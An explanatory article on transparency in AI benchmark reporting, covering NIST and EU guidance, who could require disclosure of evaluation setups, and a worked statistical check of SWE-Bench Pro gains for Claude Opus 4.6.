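NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, covers language models and agents and is meant mainly for technical staff. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the guide recommends that evaluators document what they want to measure, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark. According to Princeton University, it also suggests reporting results for individual tasks and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They think repeated runs should be a basic requirement.

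A companion report from NIST, AI 800-3, tests a type of statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of benchmark scores. Using results for 22 language models on three benchmarks, it finds that this type of model is often more precise than current methods.

None of this guidance is binding. NIST describes adoption as voluntary, and AI 800-2 was still a draft when NAAIMES built on it in July 2026. NAAIMES's own document is also only advice, and it leaves agent evaluations to other guides, although undisclosed choices can change scores most in those evaluations. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft from the same month, covers datasets and models but not whole AI systems, because NIST considers documentation of systems less mature. Its "shall" requirements apply only to companies that claim to follow the document.

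The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and, as NAAIMES notes, requires model evaluations to be reproducible. But that requirement is in the safety and security chapter and applies to companies that signed the code, so it does not oblige a developer to explain the coding scores in an announcement.

### Who could require disclosure

Benchmark owners can act fastest, since they can refuse to list a score that lacks a complete entry. ARC Prize can remove results and ban companies that manipulate them. Developers can still publish scores on their own websites, but a benchmark's owner can decline to call those scores official.

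Journals and conferences could reject papers that omit the setup. Zhang and colleagues want reviewers to ask about the scaffold as routinely as they ask about other experimental settings. This would help with academic studies, few of which report every setting. It wouldn't affect most release announcements, because they never go through peer review.

Buyers can require disclosure by contract. An evaluator might discover, three months after a test, that its harness was misconfigured. According to a commentary in the cybersecurity outlet SC Media, buyers should therefore demand a dated record of each run with the harness version and configuration, a warning if the evaluator finds a serious defect in anything their test used, and the right to have past runs checked for that defect. The proposal is for security tests, but the same record would show which benchmark scores a faulty scaffold had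 affected. Governments are large buyers too. NIST says its AI centre has an agreement with the US General Services Administration to support evaluation during federal procurement, which gives officials an opportunity to ask for such records.

Developers have reason to resist full disclosure, since a scaffold may contain trade secrets. Amironesei and Dunietz list protecting proprietary information among the outcomes a company weighs when deciding what to document. Trade secrecy justifies keeping some source code private, but it is a poor reason to withhold the step limit, the reasoning effort or the number of runs, which would help a competitor very little. A developer with a secret scaffold can also run its model in a public one and report both scores.

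Test security is a good reason to withhold logs of private tasks, because the logs contain the questions, but it is not a reason to withhold the settings. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that the results of dangerous-capability evaluations can themselves help malicious users, so a developer may have to show some details only to a regulator or a trusted auditor.

Independent tests reduce how much readers have to take on trust. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme will start with models that process both images and text, so it won't soon replace developers' own coding scores.

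### How to check a reported gain

A reader can check most claims of progress in five steps:

1. Find the earlier score, and make sure that the same organisation measured it on the same version of the tasks.
2. List everything that changed besides the model, using the items in the example entry. Treat anything undisclosed as possibly changed.
3. Look for an independent run of both models in one setup.
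4. Compare the gain with its standard error.
5. Decide whether the claim is about the model or about the model together with its scaffold and tools.

Step 2 alone would have cut GPT-6 Astra's apparent gain on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 from 92 points to 55. For coding, Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test of the whole procedure because three organisations have published SWE-Bench Pro scores for both it and Opus 4.5.

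| Who ran the test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gain in points | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51.6% | 53.4% | 1.8 | Anthropic's own setup |
| CAIS | 51.4% | 56.7% | 5.3 | Terminus-2 for both |
| Scale | 45.9% | 51.9% | 6.0 | mini-SWE-agent marked for Opus 4.6 only |

The right earlier score to compare with Anthropic's 53.4% is Anthropic's own 51.6%, which gives a gain of 1.8 points. Using Scale's 45.9% instead would give a gain of 7.5 points, about four times as large.

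Next, the reader should check whether Anthropic used the same prompt, reasoning effort, run limits and scaffold for both models. Scale's six-point gain is weak evidence because the scaffold probably changed along with the model.

CAIS provides the independent comparison in a fixed scaffold. To judge its 5.3 points, suppose that it ran each model once on all 731 public tasks and that the two models got different results on 20% of them, or 146 tasks. A gain of 5.3 points is about 39 tasks, so the standard error of the gain is

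√(146 − 39² / 731) / 731 ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. The gain is more than three standard errors, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the 95% range runs from about 2 to 8.5 points. With the same assumptions, Anthropic's 1.8 points are only about one standard error, so its figures alone would not show that Opus 4.6 is better. CAIS could replace the assumed 20% with the real number by publishing its results task by task.

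The CAIS result supports a claim about the models, but only in a plain command-line scaffold. Anthropic's gain may be smaller because its own setup already gave Opus 4.5 some of the help that Opus 4.6 no longer needs, or the two gains may differ by chance. A company that uses Claude Code would need to compare both models in that product before expecting five more solved tasks in every hundred.
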